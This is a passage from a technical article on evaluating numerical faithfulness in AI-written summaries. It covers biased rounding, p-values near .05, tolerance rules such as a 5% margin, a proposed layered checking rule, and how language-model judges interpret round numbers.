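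The final rounding was arithmetically correct in all these cases, but managers had adjusted the number beforehand. The appendix links the missing fours to accruals, which are accounting entries for items such as bills that customers haven't yet paid. A checker that compares the rounded number with the unrounded one will find nothing wrong. Models can create the same problem when they calculate a rate. If 22 of the 488 patients who took a drug had side effects, the rate is 4.51%, which rounds to 5%. Including one more patient, who enrolled but never took the drug, lowers the rate to 4.499%, which rounds to 4%. A judge should therefore check how the model calculated a number before checking how it rounded it.

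The published version of *Quadrophobia* (2022) found that the shortage of fours was especially marked when rounding up let a company meet analysts' forecasts. The shortage also predicted later corrections to the accounts, SEC enforcement and lawsuits by groups of investors. Grundfest and Malenko point out that the pattern is associated with other problematic accounting even if proper accounting practices produced it. A judge who finds that a model's rounding favours one side might reasonably check the rest of the text more closely, though the evidence linking such rounding to other problems comes only from companies.

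### *P*-values near .05

Scientists have a similar incentive. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, results with a *p*-value below .05 count as statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish them.

Krawczyk (2015), in *The Search for Significance*, collected more than 135,000 *p*-values from five psychology journals. For about 27,000 of them, the papers also gave the test statistic, so Krawczyk could recalculate the *p*-value more precisely and see which way rounding from three decimals to two would move it. Researchers rounded 60.6% of the time when rounding would lower the *p*-value, making the result look stronger, and 52.4% of the time when it would raise it. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* = .001), though that calculation treats all the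 *p*-values as independent. Among papers where the two rates differed, 54% had a higher rate of rounding down than of rounding up (*p* = .05).

Each of these roundings, such as writing .023 as .02, could be correct by itself. A tendency to favour one side shows up only when someone also counts the values that researchers could have rounded but didn't.

Journals are unlikely to have produced this pattern by rejecting papers whose rounded values looked weak, at least for values between .02 and .03. Krawczyk estimated that two shifts of less than half a percentage point in a single *p*-value would together have to raise the chance of publication by 74%, even though a paper in the sample contained about 30 *p*-values on average. Krawczyk also stresses that the data don't show conscious fraud, because researchers can sincerely come to believe that the choice that suits them is right.

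Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology*, recalculated 2,470 results that papers had reported as exactly .05 and found that the true value was above .05 in 67.45% of cases. Some of these were rounded correctly, since .052 rounds to .05, although the review *Big little lies* describes them all as incorrectly rounded. After allowing for ordinary rounding, Hartgerink and colleagues found that 13.81% of the results were too high to be reported as .05 and 7.85% were too low.

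They also looked at results reported as .04, .03 and .02, where rounding doesn't move a result across a threshold. Between 50% and 54% of those had true values above the reported one, so the 67.45% at .05 is unusual. But some of the excess may not come from rounding. Krawczyk found that researchers usually report values just below .05 as "*p* < .05" and give the number only when it is just above. Many results such as .048 would then be missing from the 2,470, so results such as .052 would be overrepresented.

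*Big little lies* cites a survey in which 22% of researchers admitted to "rounding off" *p*-values. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes a study by Leggett and colleagues in which the share of .05 values that were wrongly rounded down rose from 19% in 1965 to 42% in 2005, although that study had only 93 such values.

### Testing the direction

A judge can apply the same methods to a model's text:

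1. Write down the conclusion that the text favours.
2. List every source number that the text uses, including those it leaves exact.
3. For each rounded number, subtract the source number from the reported number and note whether the error helps or hurts the conclusion.
4. Count the errors on each side and work out how often even-handed rounding would be at least as lopsided.

For a summary that recommends the drug, the list might begin like this:

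| Source number | Reported number | Error | Effect on the case for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 489 patients | 500 | +11 | Helps, because the trial looks larger |
| 39.6% responded | 40% | +0.4 | Helps |
| 4.4% had serious side effects | 4% | −0.4 | Helps |
| $1,460 per patient | $1,500 | +$40 | Hurts, because the drug looks more expensive |

If rounding is even-handed, each error is as likely to help as to hurt, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 16 flattering errors out of 20 is then

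(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.006,

where the numbers in brackets are the ways of getting 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Hartgerink and colleagues used the same kind of test on their *p*-values. If the judge didn't decide beforehand which side the text favours, the probability doubles to 0.012, because 16 unflattering errors would have seemed just as suspicious.

Most summaries contain too few roundings for this test. Even if all four errors in a summary are flattering, an even-handed model would produce that result with probability 1/16, so the evidence is weak. The test also misses slight bias. A model whose rounding errors are flattering 60% of the time will reach 16 out of 20 in only about one set in twenty. Pooling many summaries helps, because an even-handed model would produce at least 120 flattering errors out of 200 with a probability of only about 0.003. But a judge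 who tests a thousand sets of 20 errors from even-handed models should expect about six sets to reach 16 by chance.

The count also leaves out the size of each error, so one large unflattering error could outweigh several tiny flattering ones. A judge should report the sizes alongside the count on a comparable scale, such as each error as a share of the rounding cell's width.

### Innocent reasons for a lopsided count

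If a model rounds every number to the nearest whole percentage, each number determines whether it is rounded up or down. If 16 of a report's 20 numbers happen to round in the drug's favour, the summary still favours the drug and may need its decimals back, but the count doesn't show whether the model tends to favour one side when it rounds.

Krawczyk's comparison separates the two cases by including the numbers that the model left exact. Suppose a report has 40 numbers, and rounding would make the drug look better for 20 of them and worse for the other 20. If the model rounds 15 of the first group and only five of the second, the probability of a gap that large is about 0.002 if the model favours neither side. If it rounds all 40, there is no gap between the groups.

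Some conventions always round in one direction. For example, people give their age in completed years, so someone aged 39.9 is 39. A model that cuts off decimals will lower benefits and harms alike, but in a paragraph that lists only side effects, every error will make the treatment look better. The judge can check whether the model rounds favourable numbers of the same kind in the same way.

Errors may also depend on one another. If a summary repeats "40%" four times, the repeats count as one rounding. If the 20 roundings are really five numbers that each appear four times, then 16 out of 20 is only four out of five, and even-handed rounding would give four or more with a probability of 0.19. A response rate and its complement also count as one rounding, since rounding 39.6% up to 40% forces 60.4% down to 60%. Counting each independent source number once avoids most of this dependence, and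 when pooling summaries a judge can follow Krawczyk and treat each text as a single observation.

Judges can introduce their own bias when they decide which rounding errors favour one side. For example, it may be unclear whether rounding up a trial's size favours the drug when the summary is mainly about side effects. One person should settle such questions from the source alone, before a second person looks at how the model rounded.

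### What is known about models

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured the direction of rounding in models' summaries or in AI agents' reports of their own results. There is evidence that models tend to produce round numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models recommended without web search were multiples of five. But the models were choosing those percentages, not reporting them from a source, so there was no true value to round up or down.

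Other distortions in summaries do favour one side. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in people's. Changing "in this group of patients" to "in patients" makes a finding seem more important, as would rounding its numbers up.

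Models sometimes make a text less favourable when they summarise it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change when older models summarised Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. The direction may also depend on whether the model already agrees with the claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model agreed with in only one version. Every model summarised the claims it agreed with more faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

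The same paired design would suit rounding. A researcher could write two versions of a trial report with the same digits, one in which 39.6% of patients recovered and one in which 39.6% had serious side effects. Writing "40%" makes the drug look slightly better in the first version and slightly worse in the second, so a general habit of rounding to whole percentages would affect both equally. The researcher would then count only the pairs in which the model rounds one version and not the other. If there were 30 such pairs, a model that favoured neither side would round the recovery version in 21 or more of them only about 2% of the time.

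## Setting a rule for checking numbers in summaries

The checks so far rely on a person who knows what a summary is for. A team that evaluates thousands of summaries needs a rule that a program can apply to each number. Programs commonly require an exact match, allow a fixed percentage error, accept only correct roundings, or ask a model whether the source supports the whole sentence. Each approach gets some ordinary cases wrong, and little evidence supports the popular margin of 5%.

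### Exact match

An exact-match rule converts both numbers to the same format and accepts them only if they are identical. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert answers to questions about charts, turning "seven" into 7, "2.5km" into 2,500 metres and "2 days" into 48 hours. The team checked 100 examples from each of two datasets, and more than 97% were right. One conversion drops the letter from "5K" so that it matches a correct answer of 5. That can make sense if a chart's axis is already in thousands, but in a summary it would accept a number a thousand times too large.

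Requiring numbers in a summary to match the source exactly catches miscopied digits and wrong years. It also rejects "2.5 million" for 2,487,000, so a team that ranks models this way will favour those that copy every digit, even where readers would remember a round number better.

The rule can also fail when the source has already rounded its numbers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automatic tests for claims in research papers, describes a claimed gain of 21.8 points, the difference between scores of 79.1 and 57.3. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the difference could be off by up to 0.1. If the unrounded scores were 79.14 and 57.26, the gain would round to 21.9. Seven of the study's 14 inconclusive verdicts had this cause, and only unrounded results or a new run of the experiment could settle them. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "can't tell", for numbers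 that a summary calculates from rounded ones.

### A fixed percentage

A tolerance is the difference that a rule accepts before it reports an error. The usual version is relative. If *s* is the source number and *r* the reported number, the rule accepts *r* when

|*r* − *s*| / |*s*| ≤ 0.05.

For the trial's 489 patients, this rule accepts every whole number from 465 to 513. "500" passes, but so does "498", which swaps the last two digits, because the rule doesn't test whether the reported number is rounder than the source.

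The verdict can also depend on how the writer frames a fact. If 4.4% of patients had serious side effects, rounding to "4%" gives a relative error of 9% and fails. Rounding the 95.6% who had none to "96%" gives a relative error of only 0.4% and passes, even though both roundings move the same 0.4% of all patients from one group to the other.

### The Composite Hallucination Index

*CHI*, the Composite Hallucination Index of September 2026, applies a 5% tolerance to summaries. It scores a summary separately on names, on relations (who did what to whom) and on quantities, then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A number in the summary counts as matched if it passes any of four tests:

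- **Exact:** the values are identical after conversion, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
- **Epsilon:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** arithmetic on the source's numbers gives the value, as when quarterly figures of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion give $2.5 billion for the half-year.
- **Temporal:** the dates agree after conversion, as when "last Tuesday" becomes a calendar date.

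The example for the 5% test rounds 2,487,000 to "approximately 2.5 million". That is a change of 0.5%, so a tolerance of 1% would accept it too.

*CHI* records the phrase that each number belongs to, but uses it only to choose between several matches. A wrong number can therefore pass if it is close to an unrelated number. The derived test adds to this risk by giving an error more values to match. The financial articles in the study contain about 11 numbers each, and if a checker accepts the sum or difference of any two, 11 numbers produce 110 more values.

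The index's correlation of 0.66 with human scores was the highest of the methods compared. The scores come from an existing collection of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems, which experts rated for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. The 0.66 compares each system's average on the index with its average across all four ratings, so a system that writes fluently about the right topics can do well on the human side whatever it does with numbers. The correlations are much lower for consistency, the only one of the four ratings that concerns faithfulness:

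| | Average of the four ratings | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Quantity score alone | 0.39 | 0.07 |

These are correlations across 16 systems. For individual summaries, the whole index correlates with consistency at only 0.084. Leaving out quantities lowers the correlation with the average rating from 0.66 to 0.62, so checking numbers adds 0.04. With so few systems, the 0.66 is also uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.24 to 0.87.

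None of this tests whether 5% is the right tolerance. Testing that would mean rerunning the index with other tolerances and comparing the results with human judgments of the numbers. Even then, news summaries might not show whether 1% or 5% works better, because the two rules disagree only about numbers that are off by between 1% and 5%. Such numbers may be rare in news, since Huang, Chen and colleagues found that journalists seldom round the numbers in headlines.

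The published formula can't produce the quantity score of 0.95 given in a worked example. It divides two desirable terms by the sum of those two and three undesirable ones. Each term is *e* raised to a power between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 2*e* / (2*e* + 3), or about 0.64. A summary whose numbers perfectly match both the source and a human-written reference summary gets about 0.50. Copying a correct number that the reference summary left out also lowers the score, which may help explain why the index tracks relevance (0.70) better than consistency.

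### Where 5% makes more sense

The same 5% tolerance is a convention in chart question answering, where its purpose is clearer because a model may have to estimate the height of a bar with no printed value, and even a careful person with a ruler would be slightly off. Kaur and colleagues trace the convention through benchmarks such as PlotQA and ChartQA and defend it as a balance between strictness and the difficulty of reading charts by eye. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses it.

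A model that summarises a text can read "489" directly and doesn't have to estimate it from the height of a bar. *EvoChart* (2024) allows a 5% margin of error for values that a model has to estimate from a chart, but none for values printed on it. By that standard, checks on summaries shouldn't allow the 5% margin. Some rounding in summaries is still acceptable because it helps the reader, but a margin for misreading a bar doesn't measure how much the rounding helps.

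Researchers have also had to treat years differently from other numbers. *EvoChart* points out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under a 5% tolerance. *ChartQAPro* (2025) and *SketchVL* (2026) therefore require years to match exactly and keep the 5% tolerance for other numbers. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) uses a 10% tolerance for other quantities. For years, it allows a difference of one year either way, because people often know only roughly when a historical event took place.

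Kaur and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the tolerance. These are the results for their own system, for GPT-4o and for DePlot, an older model that converts charts into tables:

| Tolerance | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their system | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| DePlot | 26.0% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 43.2% |

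Their system comes first at every tolerance, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. It leads GPT-4o by one point at 0.1% and by nearly 18 points at 1%. The 5% figures may come from a different set of questions, because DePlot's accuracy falls when the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%, which can't happen if both columns score the same answers.

The analysis is good evidence that the winner doesn't depend on the tolerance. It doesn't show which tolerance a reader would accept. Kaur and colleagues suggest that financial forecasting and everyday questions may need different tolerances.

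### Accepting only correct roundings

A third kind of rule accepts a reported number if the source number rounds to it. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) uses this rule for texts that describe a database. A claim is correct if rounding the result of the matching query to some number of significant digits (digits counted from the first nonzero one) gives the number in the text. For example, 489 can be reported as 490 or 500, but not as 488 or 498. Because the rule compares each number with the result of a particular query, it also ties the number to what it counts.

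Rounding to one significant digit can change a number a great deal. The rule accepts "2 million" for 2,487,000 and "100" for 149, even though 100 is a third too low. The results also depend heavily on which rounding steps the rule permits. It accepts "10" for 14 but rejects "15", because its list leaves out steps of five, which people often use.

A 5% tolerance accepts much larger changes to some numbers than rounding to two significant digits would make. For 905, it accepts anything from 860 to 950, while two-digit rounding gives 910, a change of only 0.6%. The 5% figure may seem reasonable partly because two-digit rounding changes a number by at most about 4.8%, as when 105 becomes 110.

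### Judging the whole sentence

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first. Since it processes the whole sentence, it could in principle reject "more than 500 patients" for a trial with 489.

Entailment models vary greatly in how well they detect invented claims. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested two of them on short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. The older model's scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the share of annotators who found an invented claim, and the newer model's had a correlation of 0.67. Counting how many of the words also appeared in the longer description gave 0.63, which is nearly as high. But a word count treats "500" and "498" alike when the source has "489", since neither number appears there, so a high correlation on this task is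 weak evidence that a model can judge rounding.

Entailment models may be better than *CHI* at flagging individual summaries. On the same 1,600 news summaries, scores from one such model, MiniCheck, correlated with the consistency ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.084 for the index. However, these models don't detect omissions. "About 40% of patients responded" arguably follows from 39.6%, so a model may pass a summary that says this without mentioning that the drug fell short.

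Linguists disagree about whether "500 patients" follows from "489 patients." A model's answer depends on its training examples, and a team can't set how coarse the rounding may be or determine the limit by inspecting the model.

### The same cases under each rule

The table leaves out entailment models because their results vary by model. The last column is based on an ordinary reader with no special interest in the number beyond what the case states.

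| Source | Summary | Change | Exact match | 5% tolerance | Any number of significant digits | Likely verdict of a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,487,000 people | "2.5 million" | 0.5% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Fine |
| 39.6% response rate, with 40% required | "40%" | 1.0% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Wrong, because the drug failed |
| 489 patients | "498" | 1.8% | Reject | Accept | Reject | Wrong, a copying error |
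| 489 patients | "500" | 2.2% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Fine as a rough size |
| Opened in 1975 | "2020" | 2.3% | Reject | Accept | Reject | Wrong by 45 years |
| A 14-minute walk | "15 minutes" | 7.1% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Fine |

No percentage tolerance separates the good cases from the bad ones in this set of six. A tolerance wide enough to accept the 14-minute walk also accepts all three errors, and one tight enough to exclude the response rate also rejects "500 patients" and "15 minutes". The 5% rule matches the reader's judgment in two cases. The significant-digits rule matches it in four, and would match it in five if it allowed rounding to the nearest five minutes. These cases were chosen to expose the rules' weaknesses, so the counts don't estimate how often each rule fails in practice.

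### What the human labels measure

Teams often choose a rule by checking how well it agrees with human labels. This works for rounding only if the annotators judged it consistently and looked closely at each number.

Guidelines for checking numbers often don't specify how much rounding to accept. The instructions in Schmidtová and colleagues' study list "a wrong number" as an error, such as confusing two numbers or confusing kilometres with miles. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of summaries of novels, defines a numerical error as an "inaccurate modification" of a quantity, age, time or amount, but also tells annotators to accept simplifications and broad descriptions. Neither set of instructions mentions rounding, so one annotator could reasonably mark "500" for 489 as wrong and another could accept it. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) tells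 a checking model to accept approximate matches such as "5" for 4.8, but doesn't specify how close a match must be.

Even counting errors requires a rule. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators disagreed about whether a basketball statistic such as "30-20" contains one error or two when both numbers are wrong. Under the guidelines, this counted as two errors, but some annotators didn't follow them.

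Annotators can also overlook a wrong detail in a summary that is otherwise good. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. To test whether people apply this definition, *Averaging Bias* had five language models judge each sentence of summaries that people had labelled as a whole. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the strictest one for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. A manual review of 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, in summaries that people had called faithful, confirmed errors in 61. These errors were of many kinds, and the paper doesn't report how often people miss wrong numbers.

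Labels that judge a whole summary can make a loose tolerance look better than it is. Suppose that 100 summaries each contain one harmful error of 3% in a number, and annotators label 60 of them faithful because everything else is right. A 5% tolerance passes all 100 summaries and matches 60 of the labels, while a 1% tolerance catches every error but matches only 40.

When annotators mark individual passages instead, they can flag errors that aren't there. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in hotel descriptions, with a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed. The company's experts then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that people marked information they had missed in the longer text, and a number is easy to overlook in a long document.

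The two annotators in *LongNovel* agreed perfectly on 22 numerical errors, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1.000, but this doesn't show whether they would agree that "500" is a faithful rounding of 489. They compared each faulty summary with a correct version, which makes a changed number easy to see. Many of the errors were also planted, and the changes were large. The instructions for planting them suggest changing 60 minutes to one minute, and an example in the paper has 26,000 exam candidates where the source has 20,600, a change of 26%. A tolerance of 1%, 5% or 10% would catch both errors.

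A test set for rounding needs cases where the rules disagree. For each source number, a researcher could write a correct rounding, a miscopied version that is off by about the same amount, and a rounding that crosses a threshold. After learning what the summary is for, annotators would judge each version separately, and the researcher would then test each rule against their labels.

### A layered rule

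Until such a test exists, it makes sense to combine the rules so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses:

1. Pair each reported number with the source number that measures the same thing. If there is no such number, check whether the summary calculated it. Being close to an unrelated number doesn't count.
2. Convert both to the same unit and format, and accept identical values.
3. If the number is of a kind that nobody should round, reject any remaining difference.
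4. Otherwise, accept the number only if it is a correct rounding at a granularity that the rule permits for that kind of quantity.
5. If the task or the source gives a value to compare the number with, such as a legal limit, and that value lies in the reported number's rounding cell, send the number to a stricter check.
6. Use an entailment model or a person to check the words around the number, such as "more than" or "reached".

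The team has to write down the permitted granularity. For general summaries, it could start with these settings:

| Kind of number | Permitted rounding |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as phone numbers and case numbers | None |
| Dates and years | None |
| Doses | None |
| Counts below 100 | None |
| Counts from 100 to 999 | To the nearest 10, 50 or 100, if the change is at most 5% |
| Larger counts and sums of money | To two significant digits |
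| Percentages | To the nearest whole percentage point |
| Durations of 10 minutes to an hour | To the nearest five minutes |

These settings are judgments, and no experiment has established them. The 5% tolerance is now only an upper limit on one kind of rounding, where it rules out "100" for 120. Being within 5% no longer makes an incorrect rounding acceptable. Doses need their own row because a small change can matter and a reader may act on the number directly. A 5% tolerance would allow "2.5 mg" for 2.4 mg.

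The stricter check in step 5 should require the summary to give enough digits to show which side of the threshold the result is on, or to state the side in words. If the threshold is 40%, writing "40%" for 39.6% fails. If the source rounded the result to "40.0%", the true value could be 39.96%, so the verdict should be "can't tell". When a number such as "500" has more than one possible rounding cell, the program should use the widest one the rule permits.

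With these settings, the layered rule matches the reader's verdict in all six cases in the earlier table. This is a weak test, because the settings were written with those cases in mind.

### What the layered rule costs

A program has to identify what kind of number it is checking. "2020" could be a year or a count of patients, and if the program misclassifies it, it will use the wrong row. The program can also make errors when it converts numbers. If it converts 97% of them correctly and its errors are independent, a summary with 20 numbers has a 46% chance of containing at least one conversion error. Teams will therefore need people to review some of the rejections.

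Step 5 will miss any comparison value that neither the task nor the source mentions. It will also raise false alarms, for example when a source mentions the 40% requirement in passing and the summary is about something else.

Results under the layered rule won't be comparable with published scores that use a 5% tolerance. A team can report results under both rules, since running the simpler one on the same pairs of numbers takes almost no extra work.

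Some summaries replace numbers with words. If a source says that a figure rose from 210 to 489 and the summary says it "more than doubled", the program has to recognise that the phrase describes a calculation before checking it. *CHI* reports the reverse problem, in which the source says "doubled" and the summary gives a figure that the program can't verify.

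## Using a language model as the judge of rounding

The layered rule leaves some work that simple programs do badly, such as matching a reported number to its source number, or noticing that "more than" rules out an approximate reading. A team can prompt a general-purpose language model to do this work. But if the prompt doesn't define acceptable rounding, the model will use the conventions it learned in training, which can differ from people's.

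### Whether models read round numbers as people do

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, gave three models the price stories that Kao and colleagues had used with people. For example, a model read that Daniel had bought an electric kettle and told a friend "It cost $47", and then gave the probability that the kettle had cost $50. To measure how exact a model considered the stated price, the researchers took the probability it gave that price and subtracted the probability it gave other prices within three dollars of it.

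People took sharp numbers slightly more exactly than round ones. The models showed a large difference in the opposite direction, as if "$50" had to mean exactly $50 but "$51" could mean something close to it. Only the looser reading of sharp numbers is strange, since most of Katzir and Ariel's readers also took round numbers as exact. A judge model with this habit could be stricter about "500 patients" than about "498 patients", although only the first is a rounding of 489.

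The models' estimates of how likely various prices were had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with people's. When Tsvilodub and colleagues put the models' own estimates into Kao and colleagues' formula, the results had a correlation of more than 0.9 with human answers. The models' direct answers were much further from people's, so the models seem to have had information about kettle prices that they didn't use to interpret what Daniel said.

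The researchers then added a worked example to the prompt, in which Anne says that a toaster cost $1,000. The full version reasoned about what Anne might want to communicate and about what toasters usually cost, and two shorter versions covered only one of these. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
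|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Speaker's goals and usual prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Reasoning about prices alone helped more than the full version. This suggests a judge prompt should focus on the relevant facts and leave out general theory about how people use numbers. The result is weak evidence about rounding, because Anne's $1,000 toaster is an exaggeration. The correlations also cover every combination of stated and possible price, so they don't show whether any of the prompts corrected the models' unusual treatment of round and sharp numbers.

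These models are now several generations old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *COGGYM*, a collection of 258 psychology experiments. In one story, Fred says that a new laptop cost $51, and participants rate the probability of ten prices from $50 to $10,001. People gave the literal price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. GPT-5.2 gave the literal price about 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 100% in every run. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90% to 95% in five of its ten runs. In the other five, it rated all ten prices equally, which works out at 10% each.

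Wu and colleagues chose this story because the models' answers were so far from people's, and they call such examples illustrative, not representative. The story also isn't a clean test of rounding, because 51 is a sharp number and $51 is so little for a laptop that people may have thought Fred was joking or had made a mistake. But the gap isn't limited to this story. When 30 new people took the whole experiment, their average answers explained 79% of the variation in the original participants' answers, while Gemini's explained 39%.

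A team should look at a judge model's individual runs before averaging them, because the answers can split as Opus's did. Opus's average for the literal price was about 50%, which is close to none of its answers. Other models hardly vary between runs, so ten runs of one model can't stand in for ten readers. Across the collection, Wu and colleagues got much closer to the spread of human answers by asking a model to predict how a group of people would respond. For Gemini on text experiments, the typical distance from the human spread fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. To estimate how readers will take "500 patients", it is therefore better to ask the model what share of them would think it exact than to ask ten times for its own reading, though the estimate still needs checking with real readers.

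### What models make of "about"

Models do better at recognising that some situations call for more precision than others. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) repeated on three models an experiment that Solt and colleagues had run with 371 people. In one of its six scenarios, Jamie says that a stolen bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". The listener is either an insurance agent handling the claim or a friend thinking of buying a bicycle. Participants rated Jamie on a seven-point scale for qualities such as competence.

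People rated speakers who left out "about" as more competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared and helpful, but also as more pedantic. The advantages other than helpfulness grew when the listener needed a precise answer, as the insurance agent did. So "about" can make people think less of a speaker even if, as Williams and Power found, it doesn't help readers understand a round number.

The models reproduced the direction of all ten effects that had been statistically significant in people, but not always their size. Mühlenbernd divides the size of each effect in the model by its size in people, so a perfect match gives a ratio of 1. If people rate the precise speaker 0.4 points higher and a model rates that speaker 1 point higher, the ratio is 2.5, which is 1.5 away from a perfect match. The table gives the average distance from 1 under four prompts:

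| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions that people had | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Adding a worked example about the choice of wording | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Adding a request to consider what the speaker might know and want | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Adding both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Drawing attention to the wording made two of the three models exaggerate more. Asking them to think of several reasons for the speaker's choice made the same two exaggerate less.

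If a prompt names the reader and the purpose, a judge model will probably adjust its standard in the right direction, though perhaps too far. The results also suggest that asking for a general quality score is risky. A model that rates speakers lower for saying "about" might also give a lower score to "about 500 patients", even though the word makes the sentence more accurate. Asking whether the source supports the sentence is safer than asking how good or competent the sentence sounds.

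### A difference of 278, reported as 300

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to checking summaries. Its dataset, VeriCite, has 1,453 sentences that cite a research paper, each paired with a passage from that paper. Each sentence is either correct or falls into one of nine error categories, and annotators made the incorrect ones on purpose. Eight models read each sentence with its passage and the category definitions, then chose a category and gave a reason.

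Numerical errors were among the easier categories. The models' F1 scores on them ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with extended reasoning and from 0.54 to 0.77 without it. F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed, scoring 0.79 with extended reasoning and 0.76 without it.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a model judges rounding. Only 85 of the sentences have numerical errors, and the example in the guidelines changes 30% to 50%, which is too large a change to be rounding. A model can do well on such cases and still be inconsistent about whether 489 can be rounded to 500.

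In one case that does involve rounding, the cited paper reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citing sentence says the new dataset has "300 more". The annotators labelled this a numerical error because the difference is 278. Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 correctly but accepted the sentence on the grounds that 300 was "a reasonable approximation". Liu and colleagues see this as an approximation bias, meaning that the model judges a wrong number less strictly when it is close to the right one.

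There is a good case for the annotators' label. The sentence gives 300 without "about", and many readers would take it as exact. Sonnet's explanation says "about 300 more", so it fits a more careful sentence than the one Sonnet was judging. The rounding error is also fairly large, at 7.9% of the true difference.

There is a good case for Sonnet's verdict too. The number 278 rounds to 300 whether to the nearest fifty or the nearest hundred, and no threshold is involved. A reader can still tell roughly how much larger the new dataset is, since the true increase is 21% and the rounded one is 23%. The passage doesn't contain 278, so the writer had to calculate it. Most importantly, the prompt defined a numerical error as "altering a key numerical value" and didn't mention rounding, so Sonnet couldn't have known that the annotators wanted an exact figure.

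The settings suggested earlier for counts limit the change to 5%, so they would reject "300" and accept "280". A 10% limit would accept both. The annotators and the model applied different unwritten rules, so their disagreement isn't clear evidence of a fault in either. It is also only one case, and a bias would have to show up across many near misses.

The word Sonnet added is a more useful warning, because models also improve the sentences they judge in other ways. In another VeriCite case, Qwen-3.6-Plus treated "device learning" as a typo for "machine learning" and marked the sentence correct. A judge prompt should therefore make the model copy the number and the words around it before assessing them.

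### Rounded claims that models reject

Models can also be too strict. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) changed the numbers in claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one test, they rounded the numbers in 170 true claims and added "about", for example turning "1,025 dollars" into "about 1000 dollars". The claims should still have counted as true.

Some models rejected true claims much more often when the numbers in them had been rounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 61% of the rounded ones. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 69%, while GPT-5 fell by less than a point, to 75%. The comparison isn't exact, because there were 260 original claims and only 170 could be rounded, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. Aarnes and Setty checked the altered claims by hand, but they also rounded dates to the nearest decade, so a model may sometimes have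 had good reason to reject a rounded claim. GPT-5's result suggests that stronger models may be less likely to reject true claims after rounding.

In another test, Aarnes and Setty multiplied the number in a true claim by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding it and adding "about", which made the claim false. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95% of these claims and GPT-5 rejected 94%. But the numbers were off by at least 40% before rounding, so the test doesn't show whether these models would catch an error of a few per cent.

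Aarnes and Setty then tried to make the models more careful by adding six short examples to the prompt. Each paired a claim with evidence that didn't match it, and all six had the verdict "false". One claim, for instance, put Canada's population at about 45 million when the evidence said 40.5 million. The examples helped the models to catch false approximations, but usually made them reject more true ones:

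| Model | False approximations rejected, before and after | True approximations accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78%, 89% | 74%, 59% |
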